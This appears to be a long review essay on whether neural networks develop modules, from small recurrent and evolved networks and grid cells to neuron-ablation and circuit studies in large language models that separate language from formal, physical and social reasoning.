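Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could combine old motifs to learn a new task. They trained networks on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together include the reversal and the memory that MemoryAnti needs. Then they froze everything except the weights from a new instruction input. The networks learned MemoryAnti about as fast and as well as networks that had already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks included the memory but not the reversal learned it much more slowly.

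This result probably differs from that of the double-addition experiment because of the inputs and outputs. All of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks use the same stimulus channels and output units, so two tasks can use the same memory without extra routing. The two sums had no inputs or outputs in common, and Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations. But common inputs and outputs can't be the whole explanation, because DelayAnti and ReactPro had them too. A direct test would be to give two memory tasks separate inputs and outputs and see whether they still share a ring.

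The shared ring is good evidence for reuse but much weaker evidence for a domain-general component, because most of these tasks concern directions on a circle and are far more alike than grammar and arithmetic are.

### Faces and objects

Image networks can develop weights specialised for a single class. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes in a set of small photographs, which removed the weights that only the tenth class needed. Accuracy dropped sharply on that class and only slightly on the rest. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

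Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used vision networks to ask why the human brain processes faces and objects in separate regions. They first trained two networks with the same design, one on faces and one on objects. According to the summary in *A tale of two lexica*, each network did worse at the other's task than the network trained for it. Features that are good for telling faces apart are evidently not the best for telling objects apart.

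The researchers also trained networks on both tasks. These networks did both well and separated the two, although nothing in their design favoured a split. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early stages remained general while the final stages contained parts dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, takes this as a reason why the brain has a separate system for faces, since that is what an optimised solution looks like.

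A comparison with other categories supports her reading. According to a talk abstract on World Wide, a seminar site, networks trained on objects together with food or cars separated their tasks less, and the human brain apparently has no comparable specialisation for those categories. So training a network on two tasks doesn't automatically produce two modules. The result shows that optimisation is enough to split faces from objects, but the brain may have developed the same arrangement in another way.

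The evidence goes beyond units that respond to faces. This matters because Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found such units in an image network with randomly shuffled weights and therefore no learned knowledge of faces.

### Costly connections and smooth gradients

Some of the proposed causes of modularity come from simulated evolution, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that do best, rather than adjusting weights with gradients. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) traced modules to the space and energy that each connection in a brain takes up. Evolution should therefore favour networks that do the job with fewer connections.

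In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) extended this idea by evolving networks with and without a connection cost. Networks evolved with the cost became modular and hierarchical, performed better and adapted faster to new environments than those evolved without it, which didn't become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

These modules are groups in the wiring, and penalising connections may not be enough to produce them in networks that learn by gradient descent. Béna and Goodman mention two lines of work that obtained modular networks by penalising connections during learning, but both needed an additional technique. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) obtained modular wiring with a different penalty, based on a model of noise in which stronger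 signals vary more.

Modules can also appear without any task. Grid cells, which help animals navigate, are active at regularly spaced locations in the environment. These cells form modules with distinct spacings, although the spacing could in principle vary smoothly from cell to cell. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) gives the average ratio between successive spacings as 1.4 to 1.7.

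Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Nature* in 2025. Its two ingredients, according to MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, are a property that changes smoothly across the tissue and competition between nearby cells. In an abstract for a talk on the model, Chandra describes how two simple kinds of interaction between cells turn the gradient into discrete modules through "peak selection". If the ground under a row of hills slowly tilts, the highest point stays on one hill for a while and then jumps to the next. Similarly, neighbouring cells settle on the same spacing until another spacing takes over further along the gradient. According to the science blog Sci-Art Lab, the number of modules stays the same when the system grows.

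Kang and Balasubramanian had already produced grid modules from a smooth gradient. In their model, the distance over which cells inhibit each other increases steadily along one axis, and excitatory connections run along the same axis. Both models explain how a continuous sheet of cells can break into groups, but all the groups do the same job at different scales. The mechanism has no obvious counterpart in a standard transformer, because the neurons in a layer have no spatial arrangement and therefore no neighbours.

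### Changing goals and interference

Simulated evolution towards a constant goal usually produces networks without modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains that even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because connections between them improve its performance. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that modules evolve and persist if the goal keeps changing in a particular way.

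The networks evolved one module for each subtask when the goal kept changing but always combined the same subtasks. For example, a circuit might receive two pairs of signals and test whether the signals in each pair differ. At first the correct response is "yes" only if both pairs differ, and later it is "yes" if either pair does. After each change, the networks quickly rewired the connections between modules. Changing goals can also make evolution faster, and Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced both effects in a model simple enough to solve analytically.

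Not every kind of change makes networks more modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated because hosts and parasites were evolving against each other. Modularity did not increase for any setting of the model, or in a version with only half of the genes involved. The result from that version is evidence against one possible explanation, which is that alternating the entire target left no constant subtask for a module to serve.

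Interference between tasks could explain why modules form even when goals do not change. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that modules arise when one gene network has to produce a new pattern of activity under some conditions while keeping the old pattern under others. This is closer to the situation of a trained neural network, where a single set of weights has to serve every task. The face and object networks fit this explanation, since features optimised for one task were less suitable for the other.

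Driscoll and colleagues also point to interference. They argue that a network that performs well has to keep potentially conflicting motifs in orthogonal subspaces, so that activity in one doesn't disturb the other. Whether this separation produces clusters of units depends on the units' nonlinear function. If activity can only be positive and training penalises large values, the penalty is lowest when different motifs use different units. With tanh units, whose activity runs from −1 to 1, similar groups of tasks still formed, but along directions not aligned with individual units. For two unrelated tasks from the 20-task set, Saha and colleagues report that 74% of positive units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with only 30% of tanh units.

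Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when networks should give each quantity its own units if activity can't be negative and uses energy. To see why the range of the data matters, suppose two quantities $a$ and $b$ each vary between −1 and 1. A unit that represents $a$ alone can have activity $1+a$, with a baseline of 1 to keep it from going negative. A unit that represents $a+b$ needs a baseline of 2 if both quantities can reach −1 together. If their sum never falls below −1, a baseline of 1 is enough, and mixing them uses less energy than keeping them separate. The quantities might be correlated in either case, so correlation alone doesn't determine whether they should get separate units. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory in nonlinear feedforward and recurrent networks.

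Whether modules form also depends on the number of dimensions in the input. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, studied tasks in which the correct response depends on context. Groups of specialised units formed only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied along few independent directions, and they formed without any constraint on the wiring. A plausible reason is that a high-dimensional input already contains enough different combinations of features for the network to find the answer without a separate group of units for each context.

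### Why separate wiring may not separate the functions

Béna and Goodman's two-part digit network starts with modular wiring, but its halves often do not specialise. In their 2025 experiments, they varied the number of units in each half, the number of connections between the halves and how often the two digits were the same.

When the digits usually matched, the halves did not specialise, because either digit predicted the other and a half that had learned about one had a lot of information about both. Specialisation increased when the halves had few units or few connections between them. If each half received only its own digit, the number of connections between the halves mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. If both halves received both digits, the size of the halves mattered most, and they began to specialise roughly when a half became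 too small to recognise both digits by itself.

Limited resources therefore encourage specialisation in this network, although they encouraged sharing in the scrambled-digit experiment. The two results are compatible because a shortage makes duplication harder in both cases. With spare capacity, both halves of Béna and Goodman's network can learn to recognise both digits, and Csordás and colleagues' network can relearn the same operation for every new task. But a shortage isn't necessary for reuse, since Driscoll and colleagues still found shared motifs in noise-free networks almost ten times the usual size.

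Even when the halves divide the work, they may divide it differently from what the researchers expected. In one version of the network, each half produced an answer, and the more confident half's answer became the output. Often one half came to determine the output while the other supplied it with missing information. The half that determined the output needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation by digit, even though the two halves had different roles.

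Specialisation also changes while a network is running. When the input stayed constant and the halves had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to exchange information. With noisy input, it kept declining over several steps. When the digits appeared at different times, both halves first specialised in the visible digit, and the half whose own digit was missing switched to it once it appeared. Measuring specialisation only at the final step could therefore miss a division of labour that existed a few steps earlier.

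## Do large language models separate language from different kinds of reasoning?

Large language models learn from text that mixes grammar, arithmetic, people's motives and physical events, often in one paragraph, so researchers have to decide afterwards which tasks might belong together. In an August 2026 study, Han and colleagues used four domains from neuroscience: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They found the clearest separation for language and the weakest for social reasoning.

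### The tasks and the models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks. Eight concern language, 20 formal reasoning (nine of arithmetic, four of logic, seven of code or simple algorithms), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Each task is a set of minimal pairs like these:

| Domain | Original prompt | Alternative prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The actresses | The actress | stand / stands |
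| Formal reasoning | 132 - 129 = | 130 - 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | A hollow rubber duck dropped into bath water | A heavy iron chain dropped into a swimming pool | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel? | Ali just lost the competition. How does Ali feel? | joyful / sad |

The six models come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. All are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-72B passed all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B passed 35. Average accuracy in the four domains ranged from 81% to 85%.

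### How far the neurons separate

Attribution patching identified the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

Two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of the neurons on their lists, and two tasks from different domains share about 6%. That difference is large, but even within a domain, most of the neurons on one task's list are missing from the list of a typical other task. So a domain in this study is a set of partly overlapping lists rather than one block of neurons that all its tasks use.

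Han and colleagues also checked whether an algorithm would find the domains without knowing the labels. It linked each task to the five tasks it overlapped with most, then merged the tasks into four clusters. The adjusted Rand index measures how well such clusters match a given grouping. If $R$ is the fraction of task pairs that both groupings treat the same way (together or apart), and $\bar{R}$ is the average value of $R$ for random clusters of the same sizes, the index is

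$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-\bar{R}}{1-\bar{R}}$$

The neuron lists scored 0.78, where random clusters average 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Since the researchers fixed the number of clusters at four, this score doesn't show that the lists naturally fall into four clusters.

The ranking of task pairs by overlap was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that if addition overlaps more with code than with buoyancy in one model, there is about an 85% chance that it does in another. In every model, overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap across domains.

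The ablation test used neurons found with one task to disrupt the model's performance on another. For example, the researchers took the neurons found with a task about pride and shame, ran the model on "Ali just won the competition", and gave those neurons the values they would have had if Ali had lost. Across 2,070 combinations of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The last two columns of the table show the damage across domains in each direction.

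| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss on other domains from ablating this domain's neurons | Loss on this domain from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

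Language and formal reasoning form a clear double dissociation, but the evidence that social reasoning depends on separate neurons is weak. Performance on social tasks fell by 7.9 points when their own neurons were disabled and by 3.7 points when neurons from other domains were disabled, and neither of the two comparisons for social reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The lists of neurons for social tasks do overlap more with each other than with lists from other domains, so the grouping may still be real.

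The separation also depends on looking only at the strongest neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating the neurons in these longer lists lowered Qwen2.5-32B's performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but the chance overlap for two lists of this length is only about 2.6%. The models therefore have many neurons that matter moderately for several domains, but this doesn't show whether any of them do general-purpose work.

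In one free-text demonstration, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model still reached the right physical conclusions but made grammatical errors. When they instead zeroed the top physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it shows the kind of failure that the accuracy figures summarise.

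### Where the neurons lie

Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the middle-to-late layers, and only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the sentence and later layers use the result for reasoning.

That is plausible, but part of the pattern could come from scoring neurons only at the last token before the answer. In some of the language tasks, the word that differs between the two prompts is at that position, as in "The actresses" and "The actress", so even a first-layer neuron can respond to the difference. In "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?", the crucial word, "won", comes much earlier. Neurons at the last position can't respond to it until an attention head has moved information about it there, and the scoring misses any reasoning the model did at "won" itself. Scoring every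 position would show whether reasoning neurons also appear in early layers.

### Could shared vocabulary produce the groups?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond only to a prompt's topic, and do no reasoning, might therefore form the same four groups.

One reply to this objection is that grouping is weak in GPT-2, which can represent what the prompts are about but can't do the reasoning. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. It did worse than guessing in those three domains because it tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across domains, but only 1.57 times (p = 0.05) without the language tasks.

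The comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-2-small has only about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. It also encodes far less world knowledge than a 70-billion-parameter model, which might sort prompts by topic in much finer detail. The baseline shows that the prompts don't produce the grouping in every model, but it can't show that the larger models' groups come from reasoning.

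Han and colleagues therefore measured how similar the prompts were and ran the same clustering on those measurements. They also fitted a regression that predicts the neuron overlap of two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether the tasks share a domain. The last column gives the coefficient for sharing a domain.

| What the clustering used | Adjusted Rand index | Domain coefficient after controlling for it |
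|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of the four measures of the prompts recovers the domains nearly as well as the neurons do, and the domain coefficient is always significant. But the coefficient is much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning, the richest measure. Similar meaning probably explains a good part of the effect, and a better measure of meaning might explain more.

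These controls also cover only the prompts, and tasks in the same domain often have similar answers. Most arithmetic answers are numbers, so a neuron in a late layer that promotes number words in general could appear on many arithmetic lists. Layout might also be one reason why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks show the model two solved examples before the question, and three of the nine social tasks have a similar layout. A stricter test would keep the vocabulary, layout and answers but remove the reasoning, for example by stating Ali's feeling in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it. If the same neurons still mattered, their role would be tied to the topic or the answer.

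### How closely the groups match the brain

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain. They did not scan anyone, and they acknowledge that brain responses to many of the 46 tasks have never been measured. They assigned these tasks to brain networks by hypothesis. For example, they assigned moral judgements to the theory-of-mind network because it is known for social reasoning. The assignment of the four logic tasks is doubtful, given the evidence Kean and Boix-Adsera cite for a separate brain network for abstract logic. The adjusted Rand index of 0.78 therefore measures how closely the models' organisation matches an informed guess about the brain's. Scanning people while they do the same tasks would test that guess.

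### Is language one module?

Five of the eight language tasks test agreement. One tests whether a verb agrees with its subject, one whether a pronoun agrees with the gender of a name, and three whether a noun agrees with "this" or "those". The language result may therefore apply more to agreement than to language as a whole.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they compared residual stream activity for 1,000 grammatical sentences and their ungrammatical counterparts, and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most. When they selected units separately from two halves of the sentences, the two sets shared 63% to 95%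 of their units, so the method gives consistent results. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss varied by model, from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model.

The three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of the units on their lists with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena, where chance would give 1%. The phenomena within some traditional categories, such as quantifiers, had very few units in common. No unit was on all 67 lists in any model, and the most general one was on 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a real category in them.

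In Han and colleagues' study, an overlap of 9.9% means that two language tasks share about 18% of their neurons. If most of that overlap comes from the agreement tasks, the "language neurons" could be largely agreement neurons. Repeating the analysis without four of the five agreement tasks would test this. Either way, the language neurons would still be separate from the reasoning neurons, because ablating them barely affected reasoning.

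The agreement result also has weaknesses. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs for others without breaking any grammatical rule, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. That is only slightly less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, and more than the overlap between agreement units and those for other kinds of grammatical error. Some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word. The researchers also tested the effect of ablating each phenomenon's units only on that phenomenon, so they have not shown that one kind of agreement needs the units it shares with another.

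Some units are shared across languages. In the Gemma model, agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared 10% of their units on average, while English and Chinese shared 2%. Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

### Shared parts and shared abilities

A study of whole circuits found even less evidence of a single language region. It tested a distinction that Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) drew in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* between formal linguistic competence (knowing a language's rules and patterns) and functional competence (understanding and using language in the world). They suggested that a model might need specialised mechanisms for formal competence.

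Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for such mechanisms in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box. For each task they found a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to do the task while every other connection carries values from the alternative prompt. The circuit's score is its faithfulness:

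$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m$ is the performance of the intact model, $m_C$ the performance with only the circuit intact, and $m_\varnothing$ the performance when all activations come from the alternative prompt. Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability 0.8 higher than "is". This difference falls to −0.7 with the alternative prompt's activations and is 0.6 with only the circuit intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest circuit whose faithfulness reached 0.85. These circuits contained, on average, 0.7% of a model's connections for subject-verb agreement and 3% for questions about coloured objects.

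The circuits overlapped little, and those for formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with those for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The prompts for the functional tasks are also written in language, so their circuits might contain the formal ones. To check, the researchers added two tasks without sentences (sums written in symbols and repeating a random token). The circuits for these two tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones.

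Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another task. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. Formal tasks also formed a separate cluster. The separation was even clearer when the researchers selected whole components, or individual numbers in the components' outputs, instead of connections. In the published version, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although a given task may not need all of them.

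However, a faithfulness of 0.11 means a circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so these circuits are related but not interchangeable. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* reports similarly mixed results, finding distinct clusters of modules but not the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems.

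These results conflict less with those of Han and colleagues than they seem to. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included every feed-forward block, and connections between these blocks made up most of what all the circuits shared. But two tasks can use different neurons in the same block, and Han and colleagues looked at the neurons. They also used much larger models and divided reasoning into three domains instead of grouping all functional tasks together. The division matters because functional tasks differ from one another. Three that require keeping track of people or objects in a described situation had an average overlap of 0.27, while symbolic arithmetic did not overlap especially strongly even with a task about which of two years is later.

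### Modules without an energy cost

Han and colleagues use their result to address whether the brain's specialised networks exist mainly to save energy. Neural activity takes roughly 20% of the human body's energy, and a brain uses less if only a small fraction of its neurons are active at once. Giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to achieve this. A standard transformer computes every neuron's activation for every token, so it saves no energy this way, and its training objective does not penalise the number of active neurons. If specialised neurons develop anyway, an energy cost can't be necessary for specialisation.

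Energy could still matter in the brain by strengthening or maintaining a division that has other causes. Language models may also face a comparable pressure. In the small recurrent networks that Driscoll and colleagues studied, a penalty on large values favoured separate units for separate jobs, and the training of large models can include broadly similar penalties.

The result also doesn't show that intelligent systems need modules, or even benefit from them. Han and colleagues compare the convergence of brains and models to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. But the six models are all transformers trained by gradient descent on overlapping kinds of text, so they are closer to one independent case than six. People wrote most of that text, which makes the models less independent of human brains than bats are of birds. To show a benefit, researchers would have to compare models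 that differ in modularity but not in size or training data.

Han and colleagues explain the separation as a way to avoid interference. Separate neurons would let a model reason about people and objects at the same time, and learn about one without disrupting its reasoning about the other. This fits the evidence from small networks, but they did not vary the amount of interference in the large models.

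## Does the answer change with the definition of a domain and the method of finding units?

Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning, but researchers who divide the tasks or choose the units in other ways often get different results. Units separate very clearly between different languages but only weakly between school subjects. The results for mathematics and social reasoning depend on the model and the method.

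### Localizers for mathematics and social reasoning

The sentence-versus-nonword localizer gave consistent results. AlKhamissi and colleagues studied 18 models, with ten in each ablation experiment, and removing the language units harmed language performance in all ten. However, removing the top 1% of language units hurt judgements of grammar and sentiment much more than judgements of whether a passage answers a question.

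They then tried two other localizers from neuroscience on ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They looked for a multiple-demand network by comparing 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. They looked for a theory-of-mind network by comparing ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten stories about an outdated photograph or written record. Both kinds of story involve something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about somebody's mind.

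If a model has a counterpart of the multiple-demand network, removing it should hurt performance most on the hardest mathematics questions. Zeroing the top 1% of units had this effect in three of the ten models. In four of the ten, zeroing the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on false-belief questions more than zeroing random units did. One model, Phi-3.5-Mini, showed the effect on mathematics but not the one on false-belief questions.

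AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that they used only one benchmark per ability and no model above 13 billion parameters, so specialisation might still appear in larger models. The theory-of-mind localizer also uses only ten stories per condition. With that few, about 1% of units would reach a $t$ value above 2.5 by chance, even if no unit in the model distinguished the two kinds of story.

### When the lowest-ranked units matter more

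In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used three false-belief benchmarks and three benchmarks of mathematical or visual reasoning. For each localizer, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest $t$ values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%.

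Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the others on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of 4,914 multiple-choice questions, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random ones. Removing the units from the arithmetic localizer also lowered accuracy on all three false-belief benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

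Jamaa and colleagues treat the bottom units as the least involved in the task, but $t$ can be negative, which makes the result for these units less strange. A unit with a $t$ of −12 in the arithmetic contrast distinguishes hard sums from easy ones as reliably as a unit with a $t$ of +12, but its activation is higher for the easy ones. Units with a $t$ near zero would be a better control. The results still count against the localizer, because ablating the top units did no more damage than ablating random ones.

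Part of the problem may be the contrast between hard and easy sums. Both require addition, so a unit that helps with every addition will have similar activity in both conditions and won't rank highly. The units that do rank highly may just respond to the size of the numbers. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of material, including multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks.

The language localizer largely avoids this problem because nonwords remove most of what makes text meaningful. But it also defines "language" very broadly. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task presented in words. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that ablating language neurons barely affected reasoning. In most of their language tasks, the model chooses between continuations such as "stand" and "stands", which probably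 picks out a much narrower set of neurons than contrasting sentences with nonsense does.

### Languages and school subjects

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, August 2026) applied one method to two ways of dividing text into domains. The first is by groups of school subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second is by language, with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code as the domains. The paper studied three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total.

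For each neuron $n$, the researchers measured the average size of its activation, $M_{d,n}$, over all the tokens in texts from domain $d$. They then calculated the domain's share of the neuron's activity:

$$\sigma_{d,n}=\frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',n}}$$

A neuron with no preference among four domains has a share of 0.25 for each. To pass the researchers' threshold of 0.60, a neuron has to be 4.5 times as active in its favourite domain as it is on average in the other three. For school subjects, no neuron in any model passed, and 99% of neurons had no share above 0.388. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed, depending on the model.

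To test whether the models depend on such neurons, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for one domain at a time and measured the damage to all four domains. They then subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each domain whose neurons were zeroed and a column for each domain tested. The diagonal gives the damage to each domain from zeroing its own neurons.

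| | School subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of damage | Fall in accuracy | Rise in prediction error (nats) |
| Average on the diagonal, by model | 0.121 to 0.181 | 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 |
| Average off the diagonal, by model | 0.031 to 0.076 | −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 |

When the error rises by 1.82 nats, the probability of the correct next token typically falls to about a sixth of its original value. A rise of 3.37 nats cuts it to about a twenty-ninth. The largest effect was on Chinese in the Mistral model. Zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which means the probability typically fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The error on English rose by only 0.013 nats.

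Armstrong and colleagues also report that the four sets of language neurons overlap by at most 0.3%. This adds little to the evidence for modules, because a neuron's shares must add up to 1, so a high share for Chinese leaves little for Spanish. The sets for school subjects overlap by at most 1.6%, although removing them has much less selective effects.

They describe the damage matrices for school subjects as flat, but the averages don't quite support this. If the accuracy figures are fractions of 1, as they appear to be, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 percentage points in the ablated subject and by 3 to 8 points in the others. Ablating the elementary science neurons harmed all the subjects, but equal damage across a row raises both averages by the same amount, so it can't explain the gap between them. Han and colleagues' result for social reasoning was similarly weak, so the disagreement between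 the two studies is partly about how to describe a modest separation.

The 0.60 threshold is also very hard to meet when questions share most of their words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the decisive word of a 50-word biology question and 0.1 everywhere else, including in all the other subjects. Its average for biology is 0.198, which gives biology a share of only 0.40. The neuron would fail the test even though it is 50 times as active on the decisive word as on any other.

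The models represent the subject of a question. A simple probe identified it from their activations with more than 85% accuracy, although the researchers found no set of neurons used for only one subject.

### Does the training data decide what separates?

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens in the training data. Chinese text consists largely of tokens that are rare in English text, so training on Chinese mostly changes the weights that are useful for Chinese and leaves those for English alone. After billions of tokens, some neurons are used mainly for Chinese. Questions about cells share English grammar and much academic vocabulary with questions about differential equations, so training on either changes many of the same weights. On this account, separate neurons form only where parts of the training data already use largely different tokens.

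The account is plausible for languages, but the study compares finished models and doesn't vary their training data. A stronger test would train two small models on the same two subjects, with both subjects in one script for the first model and each in a different script for the second. The word "only" is also too strong. Han and colleagues' physical and social tasks are all in English, yet ablating the physical-reasoning neurons hurt physical tasks about four times as much as other tasks.

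The boundaries between languages also don't correspond neatly to abilities. Armstrong and colleagues gave the models 150 math word problems in English after zeroing the neurons for each language or for code. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with zeroing random neurons.

| Ablated neurons | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
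| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

In all three models, mathematics in English depended more on the code neurons than on the English neurons. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding, made with a very different method, that arithmetic and code share neurons.

There is reason to doubt Armstrong and colleagues' explanation that the effect of the Chinese neurons varies because the models presumably saw different amounts of Chinese mathematics in training. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, probably saw more Chinese mathematics than Llama did, but its score fell by only 1.3 points without its Chinese neurons. With 150 problems, the sampling error is around 5 points, and the Llama model lost even more accuracy without its English neurons than without its Chinese ones.

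### Letting an algorithm choose the domains

Researchers can also avoid choosing domains in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded the activity of every feed-forward neuron in three Qwen models on a varied set of texts. Their algorithm sorts the neurons and the texts into $K$ pairs of groups at the same time. It moves each neuron to the group that most improves a score, then does the same for each text, and repeats this until nothing moves. The score is the average activation of neurons on texts in their own module, multiplied by a balance term:

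$$B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Here $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module $k$, and their product is the module's size. Two modules of size 500 give a balance of 500, while modules of sizes 900 and 100 give 180. The algorithm therefore favours modules of similar size and could miss a small one that serves a rare skill. It also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so it can't find a shared component even if the model has one.

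Groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every level of detail that Yu and colleagues examined. With 20 modules instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model, the average activity of 15 modules predicted a text's category with 82% accuracy. Groups from a standard clustering algorithm reached 79%, so this result doesn't establish one correct division. The evidence for these modules also comes from activity rather than ablation.

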